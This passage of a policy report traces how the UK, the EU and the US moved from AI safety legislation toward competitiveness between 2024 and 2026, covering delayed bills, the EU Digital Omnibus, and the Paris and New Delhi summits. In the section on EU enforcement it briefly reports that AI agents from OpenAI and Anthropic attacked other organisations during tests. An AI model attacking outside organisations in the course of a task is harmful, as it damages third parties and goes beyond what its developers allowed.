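That closeness to companies worried the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry. In a statement on the renaming, its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), saw the British institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, as a sign that the government was turning toward military uses of frontier AI. She argued that such models are themselves a security risk, because they have cyber vulnerabilities and adversaries can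 extract sensitive training data from them. She feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would clear these systems before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

The documents don't fully support her first point. Kyle said the defence laboratory would help assess what advanced AI can do in science with both civilian and military uses, and he announced no military deployment. Her demand for independence is harder to answer, because the institute relied on the goodwill of companies that its own department was courting. Making it an arm's-length body would have partly met that demand. Kyle had told MPs that he wanted to protect the institute from ministers, but about ten weeks later he renamed it and announced its focus himself.

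### How the bill receded

The bill was already slipping when Kyle spoke in Munich. On 10 February 2025 Patrick Vallance, the science minister, told the House of Lords that the government was still committed to legislation and was refining its proposals, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary debates. But the next day he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that there was "no Bill at the moment", only discussions about what one might look like (*Work of the Science Minister*, 2025). An MP had asked whether Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order had affected the drafting. Vallance replied that the institute was carrying on as before, and didn't address American influence on the bill.

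Computing reported that month that the government had put the bill off until summer because it feared a backlash from the new American administration. Onwurah said her committee had asked Vallance whether the bill was absent because Vance and Elon Musk had criticised Europe's approach. No minister confirmed this in public, but the timing supports it. Ministers were promising a consultation "shortly" in the week before Trump's inauguration, and they stopped giving dates within a month of it.

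American pressure explains why the delay began better than why it lasted, because ministers also kept changing the bill's purpose. In April, Vallance told lawmakers that it would focus on artificial general intelligence (usually defined as AI that can match people at most mental work) and superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability). Hersey (2025), in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*, took this to mean that the government would reserve the law for more advanced technology than people had expected. By July, Kyle had put off a "comprehensive" bill until the next session of Parliament, which lawyers expected to open in May 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *AI regulation update* (2025).

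A dispute over copyright delayed the AI bill further. Authors and musicians wanted control over the use of their work to train AI models, and ministers had promised them talks during a fight over a separate data bill. In remarks reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, told the Lords on 17 November 2025 that it would be premature to settle the nature or timing of legislation before those talks ended. She also could not confirm when "any such Bill" would come. She committed to making sure that "the UK and its laws are ready" for AI, a weaker commitment than Vallance's earlier one to "bringing forward legislation", and reminded peers that existing regulators already covered AI.

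Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025, and Kanishka Narayan took over the AI brief as Minister for AI Opportunities. Narayan defended the new position in February 2026, according to the uncorrected transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti asked him which regulators could block an AI system before its release. He pointed to conditions on automated decision-making in a 2025 data law, and said that most regulators check compliance only after release. He thought this was reasonable because AI is more like the internet than a medicine, and because the AI Security Institute examines models before release.

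Narayan preferred rules for specific harms, and the government was working on some. It was making developers criminally liable for models that create child sexual abuse material, and was seeking powers to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act. He also welcomed the shift in discussion since Bletchley, which he remembered as an "insular, elite conversation" about very long-term risks.

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill, an omission that Jones (2026) called conspicuous in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. According to DLA Piper's *UK* (2026), the government instead offered a Regulating for Growth Bill, with powers to set up "sandboxes" where businesses can test new products, including AI, in controlled conditions.

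### The argument over waiting

There is a respectable case for not legislating. Vallance had warned MPs that over-regulation can kill a fast-moving technology, though he added that missing a danger is also a problem. He also thought it fairly pointless for one country to write its own rules for a global industry. In the November debate, a peer who advises AI companies claimed that the EU's AI Act had contributed to a 20% fall in the number of new AI companies there and could cost a provider of high-risk systems up to €500,000 a year. He gave no source for these figures, and most of the Act's high-risk rules had not yet taken effect.

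Lord Holmes, the most persistent critic in the Lords, argued that uncertainty itself is bad for business. In June 2026 he attacked the government's "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach" and called for a single AI law across all sectors (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ministers replied, as they had for months, that each regulator should oversee the use of AI in its own sector.

That reply is a stronger argument against Holmes's bill than against Labour's own. Kyle and Vallance had agreed that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. They wanted a law for frontier developers as an exception, because rules for hospitals or banks do not cover what a developer should do about a model that can help with a cyberattack anywhere. Later ministers never really explained why the exception no longer applied, and pointed to the institute instead.

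In an exchange on 16 July 2026, published as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer objected to that answer, saying that the institute cannot compel companies to engage with it. The minister answered that the government would "legislate where we need to". Another peer asked whether "the new Prime Minister" supported leaving AI to existing regulators. The minister did not say, and the decision passed to Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham.

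## How did the European Union move from new rules to competitiveness?

Less than six weeks after the AI Act came into force, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, published a report on why Europe's economy was falling behind. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had asked him to write it. Over the next two years, the Commission abandoned one proposed AI law and won a long delay to much of the AI Act, citing competitiveness in both cases. But it kept the rules for frontier models on schedule, and it has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

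### Draghi's diagnosis

Draghi's *The future of European competitiveness* (2024) is mostly about growth, energy and security, with AI regulation a small part. Draghi found that the gap between American and European GDP, measured at 2015 prices, had widened from slightly more than 15% in 2002 to 30% in 2023. Some of this widening reflects America's faster population growth. Per person, and adjusted for price differences, the gap grew only from 31% to 34%. He attributed around 70% of the per-person gap to lower European productivity.

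He thought faster innovation would help close it, and he found Europe weak in the technologies concerned. Only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European, and the EU's share of global technology revenue had fallen from 22% to 18% in ten years. His main remedy was investment, which he said had to rise by about five percentage points of GDP. By comparison, the Marshall Plan had added 1–2% of GDP a year in recipient countries. The rise amounts to at least €750–800 billion more each year, a figure that Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, attributes to the Commission.

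Draghi's written comments on the AI Act were fairly mild. According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, he praised the ambitions behind the Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, but warned that their complexity and the risk that they overlap or contradict each other could hold back European AI companies. He wanted simpler rules, no overlaps between the two laws, and the GDPR applied the same way in every country. He was much blunter in public, saying of the EU's technology laws, "We are killing our companies", according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2024).

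### How good was the evidence?

Draghi relied heavily on counts and a survey to show the burden of regulation. He counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states, in a passage Collison reproduces in *Draghi on Europe*. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, he also reported that more than half of Europe's small and medium-sized companies name regulatory obstacles and administrative burden as their greatest challenge.

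These figures are decent evidence that the system is complicated, but they don't measure its cost. The 270 regulators come to about ten for each of the union's 27 countries. The survey records what business owners find hard, but it doesn't isolate technology law. None of this evidence could measure the effect of the AI Act, because in September 2024 no company had to comply with any part of it yet. The gap in income per person was also nearly as wide in 2002, sixteen years before the GDPR applied, so the GDPR and the AI Act cannot explain most of it.

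In a speech in September 2025, Draghi cited research showing that the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20% compared with American ones, Euronews reported. The estimate does not cover the AI Act. In the same speech, he called for a pause in the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but not in those for general-purpose models.

Some economists and regulation specialists shared his worry but doubted his remedy. Bruegel, a Brussels economic think tank, agreed that high compliance costs were part of the problem but found his recommendations on digital policy "less convincing". It objected that he had started from a narrow measure of the digital industries, covering 5.5% of EU GDP, when digital technology affects the whole economy. *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025), from CERRE, another Brussels think tank, argues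 that regulatory reform alone is not enough because it leaves weak coordination and fragmented enforcement in place.

The Commission nonetheless adopted Draghi's analysis. In January 2025 it presented a "competitiveness compass", a plan for its five-year term that builds on his report, according to the Commission's *The Draghi report*.

### The liability directive

The first AI law to be dropped was the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed in 2022 and which never took effect. It was meant to help people sue when an AI system harmed them. Someone who loses a job or a loan because of a faulty system can rarely see inside it, so they struggle to prove what went wrong. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. In some cases, the court could also have presumed that the company's fault caused the harm unless the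 company showed otherwise.

In February 2025, the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement on the text. The proposal had been stuck for more than two years by then, though American pressure was an obvious suspicion because Vice President Vance attacked European regulation in Paris the same week.

Withdrawing the proposal removed no existing duty. The EU had just revised its general law on defective products to cover software, including AI, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put that revision into national law. The revised law covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination, so it does little for a person rejected by a biased hiring system. The AI Act does not compensate that person either, because its fines go to public budgets.

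### The code of practice

The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but gives little detail on how. It set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for a code of practice that would supply the detail, but the Commission published the code on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began to apply. Independent experts wrote it in consultation with companies and other interested groups, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

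The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs it makes much the same commitments as companies made at Seoul in 2024, but must also send the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it.

Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the code. Signing gives them a ready-made way to show that they comply, while those that don't sign have to find their own. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and France's Mistral all signed. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which deals with catastrophic risk, and objected in particular to the copyright chapter.

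The code came out during a larger campaign to delay the AI Act. Shortly before its publication, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the act. Mistral joined that appeal and then signed the code. The Commission said at the time that there would be no pause, but four months later it proposed one for the high-risk rules only.

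### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital law. In the EU, an omnibus is a single law that amends several others. Parliament and the member states agreed on a final text within eight months, which is quick for the EU. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they had hoped to finish in late April but disagreed over AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

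The official reason for the delay, given in the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was that technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. The AI Act requires a high-risk system to be, for example, accurate and robust, and the standards are supposed to set out how a company can demonstrate that. If the rules had applied without them, companies would have had to prove compliance with no agreed way to do it.

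The Commission had wanted flexible starting dates, with the final deadlines as a backstop. Parliament insisted on fixed ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The main changes were these:

| Subject | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
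| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | The Act's duties apply directly | Matching requirements under machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | Same date for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| National "sandboxes" for supervised testing | At least one per country by 2 August 2026 | By 2 August 2027 |
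| Staff understanding of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| AI-generated intimate images without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

The delay will have effects beyond December 2027, when the high-risk duties begin. The duties will not cover systems already on the market unless their design later changes significantly, and companies may go on selling new copies of the same model. The extra sixteen months therefore let another generation of hiring and credit systems stay outside the rules, possibly for as long as companies sell them unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

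Other changes are closer to ordinary simplification. Companies slightly too large to count as small businesses now get some of the same privileges, such as shorter technical documentation. Providers that judge their system not to be high-risk, although it falls in a listed category, must still register it but provide less information. The Omnibus also loosens a privacy rule by letting companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias in any AI system. The Act had allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems.

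The new bans cover more than "nudification" apps. They apply to systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. They also apply to a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with it and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent that. Fines for breaches can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

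### The rules for frontier models

The Omnibus did not change the duties on general-purpose models or the fines for breaching them. It did remove the Commission's power to give a code of practice legal force throughout the EU, so the safety and security chapter will remain voluntary. But it also strengthened the AI Office, which now supervises most AI systems built on a model from the same company. In that role, the office can search premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover.

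The Commission's powers over the models themselves date from the original Act. Providers have had new duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them for the first year (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). In May 2026 it was still negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their latest models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

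The European Commission's list of systemic risks is similar to the concerns discussed at the Bletchley summit. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the AI Office, which has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers inside AI companies.

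The AI Office sent its first formal questions within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of questions. One covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Such requests are a preliminary step and do not imply a breach.

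The Commission became more direct after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had attacked other organisations during tests. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed that the Commission had questioned companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

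Those cases may show how far the Act reaches. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models on the market, which would exclude a model that causes damage while its developer is still testing it. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A court may have to decide whether the lawyers are right. If they are, the EU's strictest rules start too late to cover some of the most serious accidents.

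### Who got what they wanted?

European industry got much of what it asked for. *The Executive Brief* (2025), from the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, had cited Draghi in its call to remove regulatory burden. When Parliament and the member states reached their deal, Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister who spoke for the Council, praised it for "reducing recurring administrative costs", as quoted in CoinGeek's *EU lawmakers agree provisional deal on simplified AI rules*. The special treatment of machinery, an industry in which Europe is strong, also suggests that many of industry's requests were met.

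The EU postponed the high-risk rules that civil society groups most wanted to protect. More than a hundred of these groups had warned in November 2025 that the wider digital package would be a historic rollback of digital rights. But Parliament softened the result. The Commission had proposed to abolish the duty to register systems that providers themselves exempt from the high-risk rules, and companies' duty to train their staff. Both duties survive in weaker form, and the bans on intimate images are new.

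The United States applied plenty of pressure, but its effect on the outcome is harder to see. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. The EU still kept its rules for frontier models, the ones that burden American AI developers most. American hostility may even have been counterproductive. CERRE's *Charting a European path to competitiveness* (2026) found that Trump's re-election had turned European attention toward "digital sovereignty", meaning less dependence on American technology.

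Judging by the texts, the EU mostly delayed its rules. It simplified some paperwork and repealed very little. The clearest case of deregulation was dropping the liability directive, which had not yet become law. Legislators overstated their case when they claimed that the Omnibus would not reduce protection, because people applying for jobs and loans will go sixteen months without safeguards that the EU had promised them. Whether the EU goes beyond delay depends largely on the standards that are still missing. Parliament rejected flexible dates, so postponing the duties again would take another law.

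## What became of the international AI safety summits?

When the Seoul summit ended in May 2024, governments and companies expected the next one, in France, to define how much risk from a frontier model should trigger an international response. The Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, dealt mainly with investment, adoption and access instead. The New Delhi summit a year later focused mainly on economic and social development. The summits have grown much larger, but since Seoul they have produced no new promise to hold back a dangerous model.

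### The French agenda

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. "Action" largely meant adoption, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The themes were innovation and investment, culture, the environment, and access to AI for poorer countries. Britain had capped Bletchley at 100 people, while France, with India as co-host, brought in more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, compares the French design to the UN's climate conferences.

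A wider guest list almost required a wider agenda, because a country with no frontier developer has little to contribute on pre-deployment testing but plenty on jobs, energy and access to the technology. The wider agenda also suited France, which announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion. President Emmanuel Macron used the slogan "Plug, baby, plug" to advertise French nuclear power to data-centre builders.

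Technology executives encouraged the change of mood. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out", quoted in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). OpenAI executives said that government leaders privately cared more about attracting data centres than about safety. OpenAI was not a neutral source, because it wanted data centres too, but the leaders' public speeches had much the same emphasis.

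People who wanted to discuss frontier risk did so mostly at the roughly 100 side events, some of which dealt with loss of control. Yoshua Bengio attended many of them, a week after publishing the first International AI Safety Report. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the policy analyst Wildeford called France "dangerously wrong to dismiss it".

### What the declaration said

The declaration, published in full by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, has six priorities. Signatories wanted to widen access to AI, make it trustworthy, encourage innovation without concentrating the market, improve work, protect the environment and coordinate international governance. They announced few concrete steps. Some founding members had launched a platform to support AI in the public interest. Signatories also planned a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs and, with the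 International Energy Agency, an observatory to study its energy use.

CSIS exaggerated slightly when it wrote that the concept of safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. The signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", said its benefits depend on "Trust and Safety", and praised Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation. But the only risks they named as such were those "to information integrity". They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, pre-deployment testing or the International AI Safety Report. Many of the same governments had warned at Bletchley of catastrophic harm.

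The Canadian list of signatories has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, while CSIS counted 61 signatories in all. China and India signed. The United States and Britain did not, nor did four other countries that had signed at Bletchley: Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines.

### Why Washington and London did not sign

Reuters reported that the American government did not immediately explain its refusal. According to CSIS, the government reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. That account is second-hand, but it fits the rest of Donald Trump's policy, including his order against "woke AI" five months later.

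Britain said it agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on "harder questions around national security". It did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, said it was hard to find anything in the declaration the government could disagree with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

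The declaration does not discuss national security, so Britain's objection was accurate. But governments often sign statements that leave out something they care about, and Britain could have signed this one and published its reservations. Refusing was a stronger statement and put Britain beside the United States. Downing Street said the decision "isn't about the US", but UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, welcomed the decision partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

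In a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated the British explanation almost word for word. She added that the government still intended to introduce AI legislation, but it never did under Keir Starmer.

### Vance's argument

JD Vance presented the American case on 11 February in his first speech abroad as vice president. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) has the full transcript.

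Vance argued that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". His examples were two EU laws, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the GDPR. He said small companies either paid endless compliance costs under the GDPR or simply blocked European users. These are real complaints, and Mario Draghi had made similar ones about the GDPR, but neither law was written for frontier models, and Vance never mentioned the AI Act. He also credited America's lead in AI to its open regulatory environment. But America kept that lead through 2024, while Joe Biden's order required frontier developers to report their safety tests, so the lead may be evidence against heavy regulation but is weak evidence against a reporting duty.

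Vance then said that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation are "very often the people who already have an incumbent advantage," and that governments should ask whether a safety rule would serve the public or the company requesting it. His suspicion is most reasonable for rules that bind every developer, because a large company can absorb compliance costs that a small one can't afford. It applies less to the American and European rules for the most powerful models, which start at compute thresholds that very few companies reach and so fall mainly on the incumbents. The large companies in Paris also disagreed with one another. Pichai wanted faster adoption, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted governments to enforce some safety measures. Bengio, an academic with no market share to protect, wanted leaders to take the risks more seriously.

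Vance promised that US technology would remain the "gold standard" and that the most powerful systems would be built in America with American chips. He invited other countries to become partners and told them not to buy from "authoritarian" suppliers, citing security cameras and 5G equipment as examples. Some governments were reportedly considering tighter rules for American technology companies, and Vance warned that America "cannot and will not accept that". He also promised that American laws would keep large and small developers "on a level playing field". But promoting American AI abroad would probably help the largest American developers most, the same incumbents he told his audience to distrust.

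He made his most sweeping claim about workers, saying that AI would make them more productive and "will never replace human beings". He promised American workers a say in major federal decisions, and said that the most immediate uses of AI, in fields from law to medicine, almost all supplement human work. Even if that was true of the systems of early 2025, it was weak evidence about later ones. The day before, Christy Hoffman, who leads the global union federation UNI, had told the summit that even modest projections showed AI displacing many millions of workers within five years.

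Vance also wanted AI free of ideological bias, and mocked image generators that had drawn George Washington as a black man. He ended by comparing AI to a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, which he had held the day before. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and tools of liberty in the right ones. The comparison covers misuse but not loss of control, because a sabre cannot act on its own. He conceded that not all safety concerns "go out the window", but did not say which ones his government would keep.

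### How people replied

American business and free-market groups welcomed the speech. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of precautionary regulation, and Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift".

In Europe, the speech looked like an open break. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against excessive AI regulation* (2025) described a three-way rift between a hands-off America, a regulating Europe and a China building AI through state-backed companies. Vance left before the next speaker, Ursula von der Leyen, could answer him. But her speech was also about action and optimism, and she used it to announce public investment. Macron told the summit that "we need these rules for AI to move forward", but his description of a European model of AI covered intellectual property, creativity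 and protecting children, and left out fundamental rights and safety. The Europeans defended having rules, but their choice of topics had already moved some way toward Vance's.

Bengio wrote on X that, according to the science, major risks were close enough that world leaders should treat them "much more seriously", and that the summit had missed its chance to do so. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, said, "You cannot have innovation without safety." The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had urged countries not to sign the declaration because it was too vague. Its president, Max Tegmark, said it almost felt as if the organisers were trying to undo Bletchley.

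Amodei's reply, which Anthropic published, was the most detailed. He expected AI systems to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He agreed with Vance that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states, but thought a lead was not enough. He asked governments to make companies disclose their safety plans and to help outside evaluators measure dangerous capabilities. He also wanted governments to track AI's effect on jobs, which he thought could be the largest change to the global labour market in history. Vance's question about incumbents is fair to ask of Amodei, since Anthropic sells AI and had a reputation for safety to maintain, but those interests don't show whether he was wrong about the risks.

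Other critics of the summit were glad to see less talk of catastrophe. *The Paris AI Summit*, by the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, welcomed the move away from existential threats but called the meeting a missed opportunity for global governance. Tech Policy Press' *AI safety met the guillotine in Paris. Good riddance* went further and dismissed such risks as far-fetched. It argued that the United States and Britain should have signed the declaration precisely because it pushed those risks aside. On that view, the declaration already gave Vance much of what he wanted.

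### The promise from Seoul

By the time of the Paris summit, many of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published their promised safety frameworks, according to CSIS. But none presented its framework at the summit, and several showed new products there.

The governments did little with the frameworks either. In the declaration they merely "note" the voluntary commitments made at the earlier summits. They did not list which companies had published, compare the thresholds the companies had chosen, or set a date for checking whether anyone had kept to them. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* argues that Paris was supposed to build on Seoul's promises and "ignored them entirely". That criticism is fair to the governments, but less so to the companies that met the deadline. A published framework can still be useful, because outsiders can cite it when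 the company departs from it, but no government at Paris was willing to do so. The EU partly filled that gap five months later with its code of practice, whose signatories must report to the AI Office.

### New Delhi

After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits and would rather work through the United Nations and other existing bodies. India still held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the series to take place in a developing country.

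The Indian organisers built the programme around "people, planet and progress" and divided the work among seven groups. One covered safe and trusted AI, and the others dealt with skills, social inclusion, science, efficient and resilient systems, access to computing power and data, and economic development. These priorities were reasonable for India, because it has a vast number of potential users and wants AI that works in its own languages, while most leading AI developers are American or Chinese.

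Around 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the voluntary New Delhi declaration. On safety, it proposed a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice called the Trusted AI Commons. Leading AI companies also made voluntary commitments to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and cultures. Testing in more languages is useful for safety because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi. But this commitment is much narrower than the one companies made at Seoul, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot control.

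The United States signed the declaration but still opposed international rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI in his New Delhi speech. The declaration was voluntary and dealt with access and growth, so he had little reason to object to it.

| Summit | Main subject | Main commitments | Signatories of the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks from frontier models | A shared scientific report; a smaller group backed testing before and after release | 28 countries and the EU |
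| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Frontier safety, with innovation and inclusion | 16 companies promised safety frameworks and to stop if they could not control severe risks | 10 countries and the EU |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Adoption, investment and the public interest | A public-interest AI platform; observatories on jobs and energy | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
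| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and access | Shared tools and resources; company commitments on usage data and multilingual testing | Around 90 countries and organisations |

The number of signatories is a poor guide to what a summit achieved. The most demanding promise of the series came from companies at Seoul, which had the fewest signatories, while New Delhi had the most for a text that committed them to little. Wide participation still has some value, because countries without frontier developers will also suffer if a model causes serious harm, and most of them did not attend Bletchley. Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

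## What drove the turn, and how much did DeepSeek-R1 matter?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a model called R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump took office and revoked Joe Biden's AI order. A week later the release set off a record fall in the value of the American chipmaker Nvidia, and Trump's AI adviser said R1 had proved the revocation right. The decisions that began the turn came before R1, and most of them had domestic causes, although much of the turn followed within weeks of the model's release.

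### A promise from 2023

Trump first promised to cancel Biden's order at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, weeks after Biden signed it. In the same sentence, quoted in The Washington Times (2024), he promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The Republican Party put the repeal into its platform in July 2024, where TIME found it buried among positions on abortion, immigration and crime. Republicans called the order "dangerous" and complained that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. They wanted AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. Trump also made human flourishing a goal in his order of 23 January 2025.

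Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the platform promise an "unsurprising backlash" in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. He thought Biden should never have tried to make AI law "by executive decree".

Neither the rally promise nor the platform's passage on AI mentions China. The complaint was about speech, left-wing influence and innovation. Chinese competition became a main argument for the repeal only after the decision had been made, so it probably didn't cause it. Party politics explains the repeal well enough, though it can't explain what happened in London or Brussels.

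### The veto in California

Democrats could also be reluctant to impose binding rules on frontier developers. On 29 September 2024, Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, vetoed SB 1047, which the state legislature had passed in August. The bill would have required developers of advanced models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to switch off models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm. Much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill, including OpenAI, as Gluck (2024) noted in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*.

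In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's design. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. It also applied whether or not anyone was using a model in a risky setting. He pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", and he had signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills in the previous month.

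So the veto is ambiguous evidence. The companies that fought the bill got the result they wanted, but Newsom didn't argue that the risks were imaginary or that opportunity mattered more. He was also counting on the US AISI to produce guidance on national security risks, and four months later Trump revoked the order behind much of the institute's work. If Newsom had signed the bill, a binding state law would still have been in place after the revocation.

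### Donors, appointees and Leading the Future

Some of the people who shaped Trump's AI policy were investors in the industry or close to them. During the campaign, Fortune (2024) reported that JD Vance's ties to Silicon Valley figures who wanted less regulation had influenced his views on AI. David Sacks, who became Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, is a venture capitalist. Such appointments help explain why the administration kept looking for rules to remove after January 2025, but not Trump's original promise, which he made before he chose either man.

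The industry's best-known political spending came later still. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, a month after the Senate rejected the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. It is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It says it raised $125 million in the second half of that year, but its main committee reported only $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The group's network also includes a non-profit that can run "issue ads" without disclosing its donors.

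The biggest named donors were OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each in 2025. By April 2026 the group's total had passed $140 million, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms*.

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterms, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won seats in Congress, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Many of those candidates were running in safe seats, so the success rate is weak evidence of what the money achieved. The group's clearest victory was in a Democratic primary in New York, where it spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Public First, an opposing network that wants stricter rules,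 spent more than $63 million on the midterms.

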